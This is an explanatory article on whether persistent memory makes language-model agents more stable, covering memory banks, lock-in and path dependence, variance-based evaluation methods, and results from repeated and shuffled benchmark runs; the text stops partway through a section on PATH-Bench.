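# Does Persistent Memory Make a Language-Model Agent More Stable, or Only More Dependent on Its History?

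## How a language-model agent carries experience from one session to the next

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or abandons the task. Many agents now keep records of past work and consult them on later tasks, which developers call persistent memory. Memory changes how an agent behaves without changing the model itself. Some researchers expect it to make agents more stable, while others warn that it makes an agent's behavior depend on whatever the agent happened to encounter first or most recently.

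Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text, and in most agents the weights then stay the same for as long as the agent is in use. Such a model is called a *frozen model*. It can draw only on its weights and on its context window, the limited stretch of text that it reads before it writes. During a session the window fills up with instructions, actions and results, so the agent can build on what it did ten minutes earlier. The next session starts with a fresh window and the same weights, so the agent needs some form of memory to carry anything over. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state, calls the usual arrangement episodic, meaning that the agent takes a task, calls its tools, answers and resets, losing whatever it found out along the way. The survey notes that this is convenient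 for designers, who can check most of what matters by checking the current prompt and permissions, because the past has no influence.

A *memory bank* is a store outside the model, often just a folder of text files or a database. The agent writes records to it, and in a later session the software copies some of them back into the context window. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory mechanisms, put the arrangement in one line:

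$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

The model $\pi_\theta$, with fixed weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible next action $a_t$ given the standing instructions $I$, the current observation $o_t$ and the retrieved memory $m_t$. If two sessions have the same instructions and observation, their next actions can differ only because of $m_t$ or random sampling.

### The memory loop on one task

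In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, a user asks the agent to remember that a project's API tests need a local Redis instance (a copy of the Redis database program running on the same machine). An agent might instead have to discover this itself.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the login code. The agent edits a file, runs the tests and gets connection errors. It tries two wrong explanations before noticing that Redis is not running. It starts Redis, and the tests pass. The software records the agent's actions, observations and result as a *trajectory*, and stores it with an outcome score, here 1 for success. It may also ask the model to write down a *lesson*, in this case to start Redis before running the API tests.

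A week later the developer wants a change to the payment code. In a step called *retrieval*, the software compares the request with the stored records, usually by similarity of meaning, and puts the closest few into the context window. The agent reads the lesson, starts Redis first, and passes the tests without the detour. The software then stores the second attempt in the bank too, with its own score and perhaps its own lesson.

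*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes the same loop formally. Before task $\tau_k$, the bank holds trajectories $M_k$ and lessons $S_k$. Retrieval selects a context $C_k = R(\tau_k, M_k \cup S_k, B)$, where $B$ limits the amount of text retrieved. The frozen model produces a new trajectory $e_k$ from that context, and the bank grows by one entry, so that $M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{(\tau_k, e_k, y_k)\}$, where $y_k$ is the outcome. Because $C_k$ helped to shape $e_k$, each new record is partly a product of the old ones. The second Redis trajectory is therefore weaker evidence than an independent confirmation that the tests need Redis, because the agent started Redis in response to the stored lesson and the run did not show what would have happened otherwise.

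### Trajectories, lessons and facts about a user

A trajectory is a long, cluttered record of what happened, much like a log. It stays accurate, although Wang and colleagues point out that keeping it does not certify that the agent's actions or explanations were right. A lesson is the model's inference about which details mattered and under what conditions the pattern holds. For example, "Start Redis before running the API tests" leaves out the version, the port, and the fact that the developer's laptop had just restarted. This lesson would become false if the project later moved to another database, though the trajectory would still be an accurate account of that day's work.

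Luo and colleagues use "reflection" for corrections that a model draws from a single trajectory and "experience" for general rules that it draws from many similar trajectories. A general rule is much shorter than the records behind it, so it takes up little of the context window, and it can apply to tasks that don't closely resemble any of the originals. Both corrections and rules are lessons in the sense used above, and both can generalize too far.

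Facts about a user differ from lessons about how to do a task. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes ChatGPT's memory, gives examples such as that a user is vegetarian, owns a certain camera or is planning a trip to Singapore. The company wants such memories to carry context forward, respect preferences and stay current, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" once July is over. The user can read a summary of these memories and correct it. Often no user can check a lesson about a task in this way, and the main evidence for or against it is how later attempts turn out. Good recall of a user's diet is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent now does its work more steadily.

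### From the first systems to current products

Three systems from 2023 set the pattern for later agents. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, an agent wrote an explanation of why an attempt had failed and kept it. Generative Agents, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, gave simulated characters a store of observations and reflections. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed rule that picked records from this store by relevance and recency. Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played Minecraft and saved working programs as skills it could reuse.

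Products now do much the same with plain files. In Claude Code, people write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and the model writes its own notes on build commands, debugging findings and a developer's preferences. Anthropic calls these notes auto memory, and the feature is on by default. At the start of every session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less, and the model opens longer files on particular topics when it needs them. The model saves a note when it judges that the note will be useful later, which is a weaker test than measured success.

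OpenAI's coding agent Codex saves memories more in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, skips short ones, and condenses the rest into local files. Both companies treat the notes as context that the model may or may not follow, so a note can change how likely an action is but can't guarantee it. Both tell users to put rules that must always hold somewhere else.

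The files also need upkeep. Anthropic's *Dreams*, which describes a feature of the company's agent platform, acknowledges that a memory store gathers duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. In a "dream", a model reads the store and up to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new, reorganised store, leaving the old one intact for comparison. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes another feature of the platform, a separate grader that checks an agent's output against a written rubric without seeing the agent's reasoning.

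### Two expectations about what memory does

One optimistic view is that memory makes an agent more stable. Luo and colleagues argue that in long tasks, an agent without stored state repeats searches, accumulates errors and loses track of its own reasoning. A written record of the current situation gives the model something to check its picture of the world against. Memory should also help an agent keep to its goal. Planning agents tend to choose whichever step looks best at the moment and so drift from the overall objective, which rereading an explicit goal should help correct. An agent with memory can also repeat what worked without having to rediscover it, a benefit described in the Redis note.

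Anthropic reports a similar commercial result at Harvey, which uses the platform's agents for legal drafting. In Harvey's own tests, completion rates rose about sixfold once dreaming carried workarounds for file types and tools from session to session. The figure comes from a launch announcement that doesn't give the starting rate. It also measures how often agents finish their work, and an agent can finish more work while still handling the same task differently each time.

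People who worry about persistent memory start from the same loop. *Agent Drift* (2026), which deals with groups of agents over long interactions, describes outputs that return as inputs through shared memory or conversation history. One needlessly long answer becomes the precedent for the next, and the answers keep getting longer. According to Lam and colleagues, mistakes persist and add up when an agent rewrites its own memory, whereas a mistake is confined to one retrieval when an agent only searches a fixed collection of documents.

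Wang and colleagues describe a more persistent form of this, which they call error reproduction. Suppose that the connection errors in the Redis example came from a wrong address in a settings file, and that starting a local copy of Redis only hid the fault. The agent follows the lesson in the next ten sessions, and the bank then holds ten trajectories in which it starts Redis and the tests pass. If a developer deletes the bad lesson, those trajectories remain, and the model may well write the same rule again the next time it distils lessons from them. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account. These associations do not prove that the earlier lessons produced the later ones, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that errors must grow.

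The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Luo and colleagues are optimistic about anchoring, but they also report findings that unrestricted memory growth harms performance and that agents tend to repeat what worked before even when the situation has changed slightly. Almost everyone accepts that stored records make an agent's later behaviour more like the behaviour recorded. The camps disagree about how often this influence helps, and whether new experience corrects it when it doesn't.

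### Consistency, reliability, drift and path dependence

"Stable" can mean several things, and memory may improve an agent in one sense while making it worse in another.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines *consistency* as behaving the same way over several runs under identical conditions. The definition covers the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses, as well as its answers. It does not require the agent to be correct, so an agent that fails all five runs of a task gets the same maximum score for consistency of outcomes as one that succeeds in all five.

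Agents sometimes give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents built on four different models on 200 questions, each of which required facts from more than one paragraph, and ran each question ten times. When an agent took at most two distinct sequences of actions over the ten runs, it was right 82 to 87 per cent of the time, against 41 to 65 per cent when it took four or more. Consistency was therefore a fair sign of correctness. Yet on 5.5 to 10 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, the agent was consistent and its majority answer was wrong. Such cases made up 61 per cent of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate and most consistent of the four models. Some of these answers were wrongly marked. Among the hardest questions, Mehta judged that about 30 per cent of the consistent answers marked wrong were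 correct but worded differently. In the genuine errors, an early wrong step committed the agent to a wrong line of work, and the agent repeated that step across runs. The agents had no memory of earlier runs. A memory bank adds another way for errors to repeat, since a wrong answer in the records can lead to the next one.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) defines *reliability* as the probability that all repeated runs of a task succeed. On a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 per cent in all ten. The hopeful view of memory is most plausible for the tasks the agent solved in only some runs, because a record of a successful run might help it succeed again. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover consistency,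 robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure and limits on harm. The narrower meaning is easier to use for judging memory because it distinguishes succeeding every time from merely behaving the same way every time.

*Drift* is a gradual, unintended change in an agent's behaviour, goals or stored beliefs. Lam and colleagues distinguish semantic drift, in which repeated summarising slowly distorts a fact, from procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of working. Detecting drift requires following the same agent over time, since testing ten identical copies on one morning would not reveal it.

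*Path dependence* means that what an agent does on a task varies with what it met before. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. An agent works through an ordered history $H$ of other tasks, then attempts a fixed test task $q$, called the probe. Its expected score on the probe is $P_q(H)$, and its performance is path-dependent if $P_q(H)$ changes with the content and order of $H$. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, traces the idea to explanations of why the QWERTY keyboard survived, in which small early choices reinforce themselves until they are hard to reverse. The PATH-Bench definition is weaker. Path dependence in this sense can be beneficial, since any agent that learns something useful from its history has it. It is harmful when later experience does not correct it, which is called *lock-in*.

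One copy of the Redis agent worked out in its first week that the database was not running. Another copy met the same connection errors, gave up, and stored the lesson that the API tests are broken and should be skipped. Each copy now behaves the same way every time, so repeating the task on either one alone would show perfect consistency. The second copy will keep skipping the tests as long as it acts on its note, because it cannot discover that they work without running them.

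## How to test whether memory has made an agent steadier

To detect the difference between the two Redis agents, a test has to measure how much one agent's results vary while its memory stays the same. It also has to measure how much agents that started as identical copies differ once each has its own history.

### Variation within one memory and between memories

Let $Y$ be an agent's score and $M$ the memory it ended up with. The law of total variance splits the variation in $Y$ exactly:

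$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid M)]}_{\text{within one memory}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid M])}_{\text{between memories}}$$

The within-memory part is the variance in one agent's scores when it repeats the same test many times with its memory frozen, averaged over many agents. The between-memory part is the variance of the agents' average scores. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to agents that rewrite their own prompts, skills or memories, using $\sigma$ for the standard deviation within one stored state and $\tau$ for the standard deviation between runs. Without memory, $\tau$ is zero because every copy is the same agent.

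Memory can reduce the within-memory part of the variation while increasing the between-memory part. Suppose an agent can do a recurring task by method A, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, or method B, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Without memory, the agent picks a method at random on each attempt and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. With memory, it picks at random until an attempt succeeds, then repeats the method that worked.

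On each attempt until its first success, the agent has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of picking A and succeeding, and a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of picking B and succeeding. Otherwise it fails and tries again. The share of agents that settle on A is therefore 0.4 / 0.7 = 4/7, and 3/7 settle on B. Their average success rate is 4/7 × 0.8 + 3/7 × 0.6 = 71.4 per cent. The variance in success rate between agents is (0.8 − 0.6)² × 4/7 × 3/7 = 0.0098, a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

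| | Without memory | With memory, once settled |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| Variance of one attempt, within one memory | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Variance of one attempt, between memories | 0 | 0.010 |
| Total variance of one attempt | 0.210 | 0.204 |
| Standard deviation of agents' success rates over 100 attempts | 4.6 points | 10.8 points |
| The same over 1,000 attempts | 1.4 points | 10.0 points |

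Average success has gone up, total variance has gone down, and each agent always uses the same method. But 43 per cent of the agents are stuck with the worse method, and their success rate is ten percentage points lower than it would be without memory.

Without memory, the random choice of method already added about 0.010 to the agent's variance. The agent chose afresh on every attempt, so good and bad choices averaged out. Memory made one choice permanent, which moved this variance from within each agent to between agents. It accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance of a single attempt, but it is the only part that doesn't shrink as attempts accumulate. These figures assume that the agent never tries the other method again, but some ways of scoring memories make it return to that method.

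### The test in order

The first step is to run a no-memory baseline, with the same model, tools, instructions and tasks but nothing carried over. This separates what memory contributes from what the model can do anyway. Repeating the baseline also shows how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to memory. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists several of these, including the model's random sampling, tool errors, retries, timeouts and changes in the outside environment. Memory can also make an agent much more expensive to run. In the tests reported in *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), even simple retrieval used more than four times as many tokens as the memory-free agent, and the most expensive method used 36 times as many. A second baseline that spends the same budget on retries would show whether memory was worth the money.

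Next, run the agent with memory several times through the same tasks in the same order, from the same starting memory. Only chance differs between these runs, so a lasting difference between the final agents must come from chance events that memory preserved. Freeze each final memory and test it $K$ times on tasks the agent has not met. Zeng and colleagues then estimate the between-run variance as

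$$\hat\tau^2=\operatorname{Var}(\text{the runs' average scores})-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{K}$$

and count a negative result as zero. The subtraction is there because averages over a few noisy tests differ even when the memories are equally good. Suppose the runs' averages have a standard deviation of 3 points and $\hat\sigma$ is 4 points. With eight tests per memory, $\hat\tau$ is 2.6 points. With two tests per memory, the same figures give a $\hat\tau$ of only 1 point, and most of the apparent difference between runs is noise.

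Zeng and colleagues measured $\sigma$ and $\tau$ for ReasoningBank, a method in which the agent writes up to three lessons after each task. On spreadsheet tasks, $\tau$ was between 0 and 0.6 points for all six models they tried, so agents with separate histories performed almost equally well. On household tasks in a text simulation, memory made agents using the small model GPT-5.4 nano slightly less steady, with $\sigma$ at 3.0 points against 2.4 for the no-memory baseline. It also made the performance of agents with separate histories diverge, with $\tau$ at 3.6 points, and average success fell from 48.4 to 43.0 per cent.

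The third step is to shuffle the tasks. Benchmarks often list easy tasks first, and an agent may do well in that order only because its earliest memories come from tasks it could already solve. Each shuffled order needs several runs, because a single run can't separate the effect of the order from luck. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, used three runs per setting and two shuffled orders, which is a reasonable minimum.

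The test then needs a fixed set of probe tasks, because a score that falls over a long sequence may mean either that the agent got worse or that the tasks got harder. Using the same probes each time rules out the second explanation. Before the first task and at intervals afterwards, the tester copies the memory, runs the agent on the probes with that copy, and discards anything the agent writes to it. Yang and colleagues also let only the tasks between probes update the memory in PATH-Bench. The probes should include tasks the agent has done before, to show whether it has forgotten them, and tasks it has never seen, to show whether it learned anything general.

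Probe scores should also come from fresh attempts. Scores that the agent has already used to decide what to keep are biased upwards, because a lucky score is one reason a change survives. Zeng and colleagues re-tested every intermediate version from 16 runs of two methods that evolve prompts and skills. The runs' own records showed gains growing to 6.9–9.0 points, but on re-testing the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Over the same rounds, the standard deviation between runs grew from zero to about 2–5 points, so probing only early on would have missed most of the divergence.

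The last step is to empty the memory, or restore an earlier copy, and repeat the probes. If the old behaviour comes back, the memory caused the change. If it doesn't, something else has changed. The provider may have updated the model, or the agent may have left files outside the memory store. Swapping the memories of two agents is a stricter check, because the difference in behaviour should move with the memory. Rabanser and colleagues say it is an open question what a saved copy must contain for an agent to resume from it reliably.

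### How many runs

To compare the average scores of two methods, Zeng and colleagues use the formula

$$N\ge 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$$

where $N$ is the number of independent runs per method and $\Delta$ is the true difference. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Across 171 results in nine papers on self-improving agents, the median lead of a new method over its strongest rival was 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size takes about 5 runs per method on the spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with noisier scores. None of the 171 results came with an estimate of variance, and only six averaged over more than one run.

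Testing each memory more often cannot replace doing more runs. With $R$ runs and $K$ tests of each, the variance of the overall average is $(\tau^2+\sigma^2/K)/R$, and raising $K$ does not change $\tau^2/R$. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same result for tasks in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. More attempts at the tasks in a benchmark do not reduce the uncertainty about tasks outside it.

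Estimating the spread itself takes more runs than many people expect. The table gives the range of true standard deviations consistent with a measured value of 4 points between runs, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 to 25 points |
| 5 | 2.4 to 11.5 points |
| 8 | 2.6 to 8.1 points |
| 16 | 3.0 to 6.2 points |
| 30 | 3.2 to 5.4 points |

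Three runs can reveal gross instability but can't measure it. Eight give a usable rough estimate of the spread, and showing that one method has a smaller spread than another usually takes 16 or more.

Lock-in makes small samples even riskier, because agents fall into separate groups. If someone runs the two-method agent three times, there is a 27 per cent chance that all three copies settle on the same method and show no difference. The chance falls to about 8 per cent with five runs and about 1 per cent with eight. In this example, the benefit is far harder to detect than the harm. Confirming the rise in average success from 70 to 71.4 per cent would take nearly 380 runs, even if each agent made so many attempts that its own success rate was known exactly.

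In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, one run of a self-improving method on Terminal-Bench used about 43 million tokens before any testing of the result, so 23 runs would use about a billion. A team that can do only three runs should publish all three scores and make no claim about the spread.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds, so it rises with $k$ while pass^k falls. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials of a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Seven successes in ten trials give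 an estimated pass^3 of 35/120, or 29 per cent.

GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 per cent of single attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25 per cent. If it had had the same 61 per cent chance on every task, pass^8 would have been 2 per cent. The agent must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic or hopeless on others, which the average does not show.

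Recent models still solve some tasks on one attempt and fail them on another. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54 per cent of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31 per cent all three times. On another group of 18 tasks, there was no gap between the two rates because the agent never succeeded.

With memory, pass^k depends on which attempts go into the calculation. In the two-method example, an agent without memory succeeds on all eight attempts (pass^8) 5.8 per cent of the time. A settled agent does so 10.3 per cent of the time on average, so memory appears to have nearly doubled reliability. That average combines 16.8 per cent for agents that settled on A with 1.7 per cent for those that settled on B. If the eight attempts came from eight separately trained agents, the figure would be 6.8 per cent. Ye and colleagues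 avoid measures such as pass^3 for this kind of comparison and instead report the variation between whole runs. A builder who wants pass^k should make all $k$ attempts from copies of one frozen memory, then report the results for each memory separately.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Testing whether an agent succeeds every time under fixed conditions is still a narrow test. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability more broadly, adding robustness, predictability and safety to consistency, with twelve measures in all. They test robustness by making tools fail, changing data formats and rewording the instructions, and predictability by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results. For safety, they measure how often the agent breaks set rules and how much harm follows. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

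Their measure of outcome consistency for a task with success rate $p$ is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 when the result never changes and 0 when success and failure are equally likely. In the two-method example, the agent without memory scores 0.16, an agent settled on A scores 0.36, and one settled on B scores 0.04. The agent settled on B uses the same method every time, but its outcomes are less consistent than those of an agent that chooses at random, so identical steps in a log are poor evidence of consistent results.

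Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Their agents did not keep memory between tasks, and the researchers leave drift in an agent's stored state to future work. Their dimensions of reliability still apply to agents with memory if each measurement starts from a frozen memory. Robustness to rewording is especially important to test, because two phrasings of the same request may retrieve different records.

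### What a rising score can hide

Dong and colleagues tested several memory methods on six sets of tasks. They compared the agent's accuracy over a sequence of tasks as it learned, which is the usual score, with its accuracy on held-out tasks that never entered the memory. On APIBench, which tests calls to programming interfaces, a method called G-Memory raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy over the sequence from 64.5 to 80.8 per cent. But the final memory gave little help on held-out tasks, where the model scored 67.5 per cent with it and 67.8 per cent with no memory.

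Some of the gains come from extra attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, the method ExpeL raised accuracy over the sequence from 68.6 to 80.2 per cent when it had several tries per problem, but its accuracy on held-out problems equalled that of the memory-free model. With one try per problem, it reached 73.4 per cent over the sequence.

Memory can also make an agent worse at new tasks, which researchers call negative transfer. On held-out household tasks, the model scored 75.0 per cent without memory and between 58.3 and 70.8 per cent with it, depending on the memory method, although most of those methods had raised its score over the task sequence.

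Dong and colleagues retested agents on earlier tasks using later versions of their memory. Scores often improved after a few updates, but the improvement fluctuated or faded as more updates followed. Even when an agent repeated a task immediately after storing the experience and the feedback from it, its score often rose by less than 5 points and sometimes fell. Forgetting, measured as the best earlier score on a task minus the current one, generally grew with the number of updates.

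The forgetting figures need to be corrected for chance before their size can be trusted. An agent that has no memory and succeeds at random 70 per cent of the time will succeed in at least one of two checks 91 per cent of the time, and this definition counts the 21-point difference as forgetting. Over five checks, the difference grows to 30 points. Zeng and colleagues met the same bias when they picked the best of up to 100 candidate skills, so they compared their results with what chance would produce if all the skills were equally good. Applying the forgetting measure to the no-memory baseline would provide a similar comparison here. The finding that early improvements fade is more reliable because it is based on the difference between two scores, not on the best of several.

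## What repeated runs and reordered tasks show

Ye and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research re-tested two well-known memory methods with repeated runs and shuffled tasks. Agent Workflow Memory condenses each successful trajectory into a short list of steps and puts every stored list into the context window on later tasks. ReasoningBank draws lessons from failures as well as successes, and retrieves only the lessons most relevant to the current task.

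The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and worked entirely in a web browser. WebArena has 812 tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and the code host GitLab. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that involve images, and SCUBA has 267 in customer-management software. After each task, the researchers told the memory-writing model whether the benchmark had counted the attempt as a success, so errors in self-grading cannot explain the results.

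### Three runs of the same agent

The three benchmarks divide into 12 groups of tasks, so two memory methods give 24 comparisons with the no-memory baseline. The standard deviation across three runs was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons, and more than 50% higher in 11. On GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory, 7.8 with ReasoningBank, and 2.8 with Agent Workflow Memory.

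A very weak link between tasks can cause an increase like the one on GitLab. Without memory, the outcome of one task has no effect on the next, but with memory one early lesson can push many later tasks the same way. If each of $n$ tasks has variance $v$ and any two outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of a run's average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

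On the 180 GitLab tasks, ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation of the run score from 2.0 to 3.3 points. If the per-task variance $v$ stayed the same, an average correlation of about 0.01 between task outcomes would be enough to cause this increase. Memory could therefore make the score of a whole run much harder to predict without affecting most tasks.

It is less certain that memory usually widens the spread. With three runs per setting, a standard deviation has to grow more than sixfold for a single comparison to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only one of the 24 did. The spread increased in 17 of the 24 comparisons, which is better evidence, but the two methods share each baseline. If memory had no effect, 24 independent comparisons would give 17 or more increases about 3 per cent of the time. Sharing the baselines raises that to about 6 per cent, because an unusually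 steady baseline makes both methods look erratic.

The count also covers only the benchmarks' default task order. In Ye and colleagues' detailed results for shuffled orders, the spread rose in 17 of 36 further comparisons, no more than chance would produce. Other models gave mixed results too. On WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 8 of 12 cases with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

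Some of the increases in spread persisted in further tests. The researchers extended the default-order test of ReasoningBank on WebArena to six runs, and the spread was still larger than the baseline's in five of six groups. On GitLab tasks, the standard deviation was 2.8 points with ReasoningBank and 1.5 for the baseline. They also tested a third method on simulated office work, in which an agent edits its own memory files. The spread rose in 10 of 16 cases, and on file-storage tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.7 to 14.1 points.

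Memory can clearly make some agents less repeatable, but the evidence does not show that it does so in general. The agent attempted each task only once per run, so the results also cannot separate variation between attempts that start from the same memory from variation caused by differences between memories. A pass through all 812 WebArena tasks cost about $25 without memory, and the researchers expected memory to add little to that, so many teams could afford more than three runs.

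### What happened when the tasks were shuffled

Task order had a larger and more regular effect on average success. The table gives average success over three runs, in per cent. Order makes no difference to an agent without memory.

| Benchmark and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default order | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
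| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default order | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points in the default WebArena order could easily be luck (p = 0.23). With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points, still not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the two shuffled orders, it scored an average of 4.5 points below the baseline, a loss that testing only the default order would have missed.

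The default order tends to put easy tasks first. On some parts of the benchmarks, an agent without memory passes about 75 per cent of the earliest tasks but fewer than 40 per cent of those after task 150. That easy start may explain the result, but shuffling also breaks up any stretches of similar tasks, so difficulty might not be the only cause.

Shuffling the tasks did not always lower ReasoningBank's scores. On VisualWebArena, it did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one. On WebArena, however, both models scored lower with ReasoningBank after a shuffle than they did without memory. GPT-OSS-120B scored 40.6 per cent without memory, 40.5 with ReasoningBank in the default order and 37.0 after a shuffle. The corresponding scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 49.0, 51.0 and 48.0.

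Ye and colleagues suggest that memory helps stronger agents less. In its developers' tests, ReasoningBank raised success on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent, while the newer agent without memory scored 55.3 per cent on a comparable set. The GPT-OSS-120B result does not fit this explanation well, because that agent had plenty of room to improve but gained nothing.

### How a lucky workaround spread

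One of WebArena's map tasks shows how a bad lesson can get into memory. The task is to check whether a driver can get from Pittsburgh airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page produced no route, so the agent took the coordinates of both places from its URL. It applied the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, and got 21.7 km. It multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for the roads, assumed typical speeds, and answered yes.

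The benchmark checks only that the answer contains the word "yes", so it counted the attempt as a success. The model then wrote a lesson recommending page coordinates as a "robust routing fallback", with a multiplier of roughly 1.2 to 1.4. On later travel-time tasks, the agent retrieved lessons like this one and estimated distances when it should have used the site's route planner. The estimates were sometimes right, which gave the model more apparent successes to learn from.

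It was a matter of chance when the formula first entered memory, and the earlier it did, the more often the agent retrieved it. This is partly because an early lesson can be retrieved in more of the remaining tasks. With ReasoningBank in the default task order, average success on map tasks fell from 53.2 to 48.6 per cent, and the gap between runs grew from 2.8 to 8.3 points. Ye and colleagues suggest the formula as one possible cause of the wider gap. Deleting it from the memories and repeating the map tasks would test this directly.

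They found other lessons that sounded sensible but were useless in this setting. The model often recommended APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data) to an agent that could only use a browser. It also recommended asking the user for confirmation when there was no user to answer, which could leave the agent waiting until time ran out. In one shopping task, the customer had spent nothing, and the agent correctly answered "$0.00". The grader marked this wrong because the expected answer was "0", and the model stored advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

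Ye and colleagues attribute such lessons to underspecification, meaning that the memory-writing model lacked information about what the agent could do and the exact requirements of each task. To test this, they gave the model the grading criteria, the scores, and a record of which clicks and entries had failed, and told it to avoid APIs and requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 49.8 to 52.7 per cent in the first shuffled order, rose by 1.1 points in the second, and stayed about the same in the default order.

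They report that this recovered 31 per cent of the lost performance, but their scores imply 44 per cent overall, with 2.9 of 5.0 points recovered in one order and 1.1 of 4.1 in the other. The agent still did worse than it would have with no memory. Ordinary work rarely has grading criteria as exact as a benchmark's, but a builder can easily supply the other two kinds of information.

### Helpful and interfering histories

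Shuffling the tasks shows that order matters, but not which earlier tasks helped and which did harm. In PATH-Bench, Yang and colleagues choose the earlier tasks deliberately, then measure how an agent's score on a probe task changes.

Researchers tested which tasks help which by giving a model one solved task as an example and measuring how much its score on another task changed. They tested every pair among 120 coding tasks, and every pair among 120 tool-use tasks, with three models. They labeled a pair helpful, neutral or interfering if at least two models agreed on the direction of the effect. A separate check on 50 coding tasks supported these labels. Giving a model 3 to 12 helpful examples raised scores by 9 to 14 points, and giving it the same number of interfering examples lowered them by 10 to 16.

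Each test sequence starts with the probe, while the agent's memory is empty. The agent then does five helpful tasks as a warm-up and repeats the probe. It goes on to 100 other tasks, repeating the probe every 6 to 12 tasks. Of these 100 tasks, 70 per cent help with the probe in a helpful history, and 70 per cent hurt in an interfering one. The study tested eight memory methods on 50 sequences of each kind, five times each, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

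Let $p_i$ be the score on the $i$th of $n$ probes, so that $p_1$ is the score with empty memory and $p_2$ the score after the warm-up. Forward transfer compares later scores with the first, and forgetting measures how far they fall below the second:

$$\text{Forward transfer}=\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}(p_i-p_1)$$

$$\text{Forgetting}=\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}\max(0,\;p_2-p_i)$$

On the coding tasks, all eight agents ended below their warm-up score under interfering histories. Five also fell below it under helpful ones, so even mostly useful experience can reduce an earlier gain.

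Chance also inflates this measure of forgetting, because it counts falls and ignores rises. Yang and colleagues report the rises separately as backward transfer. The net change is backward transfer minus forgetting. The table splits each agent's forward transfer on coding tasks, in points, into the gain from the warm-up and the average net change afterwards.

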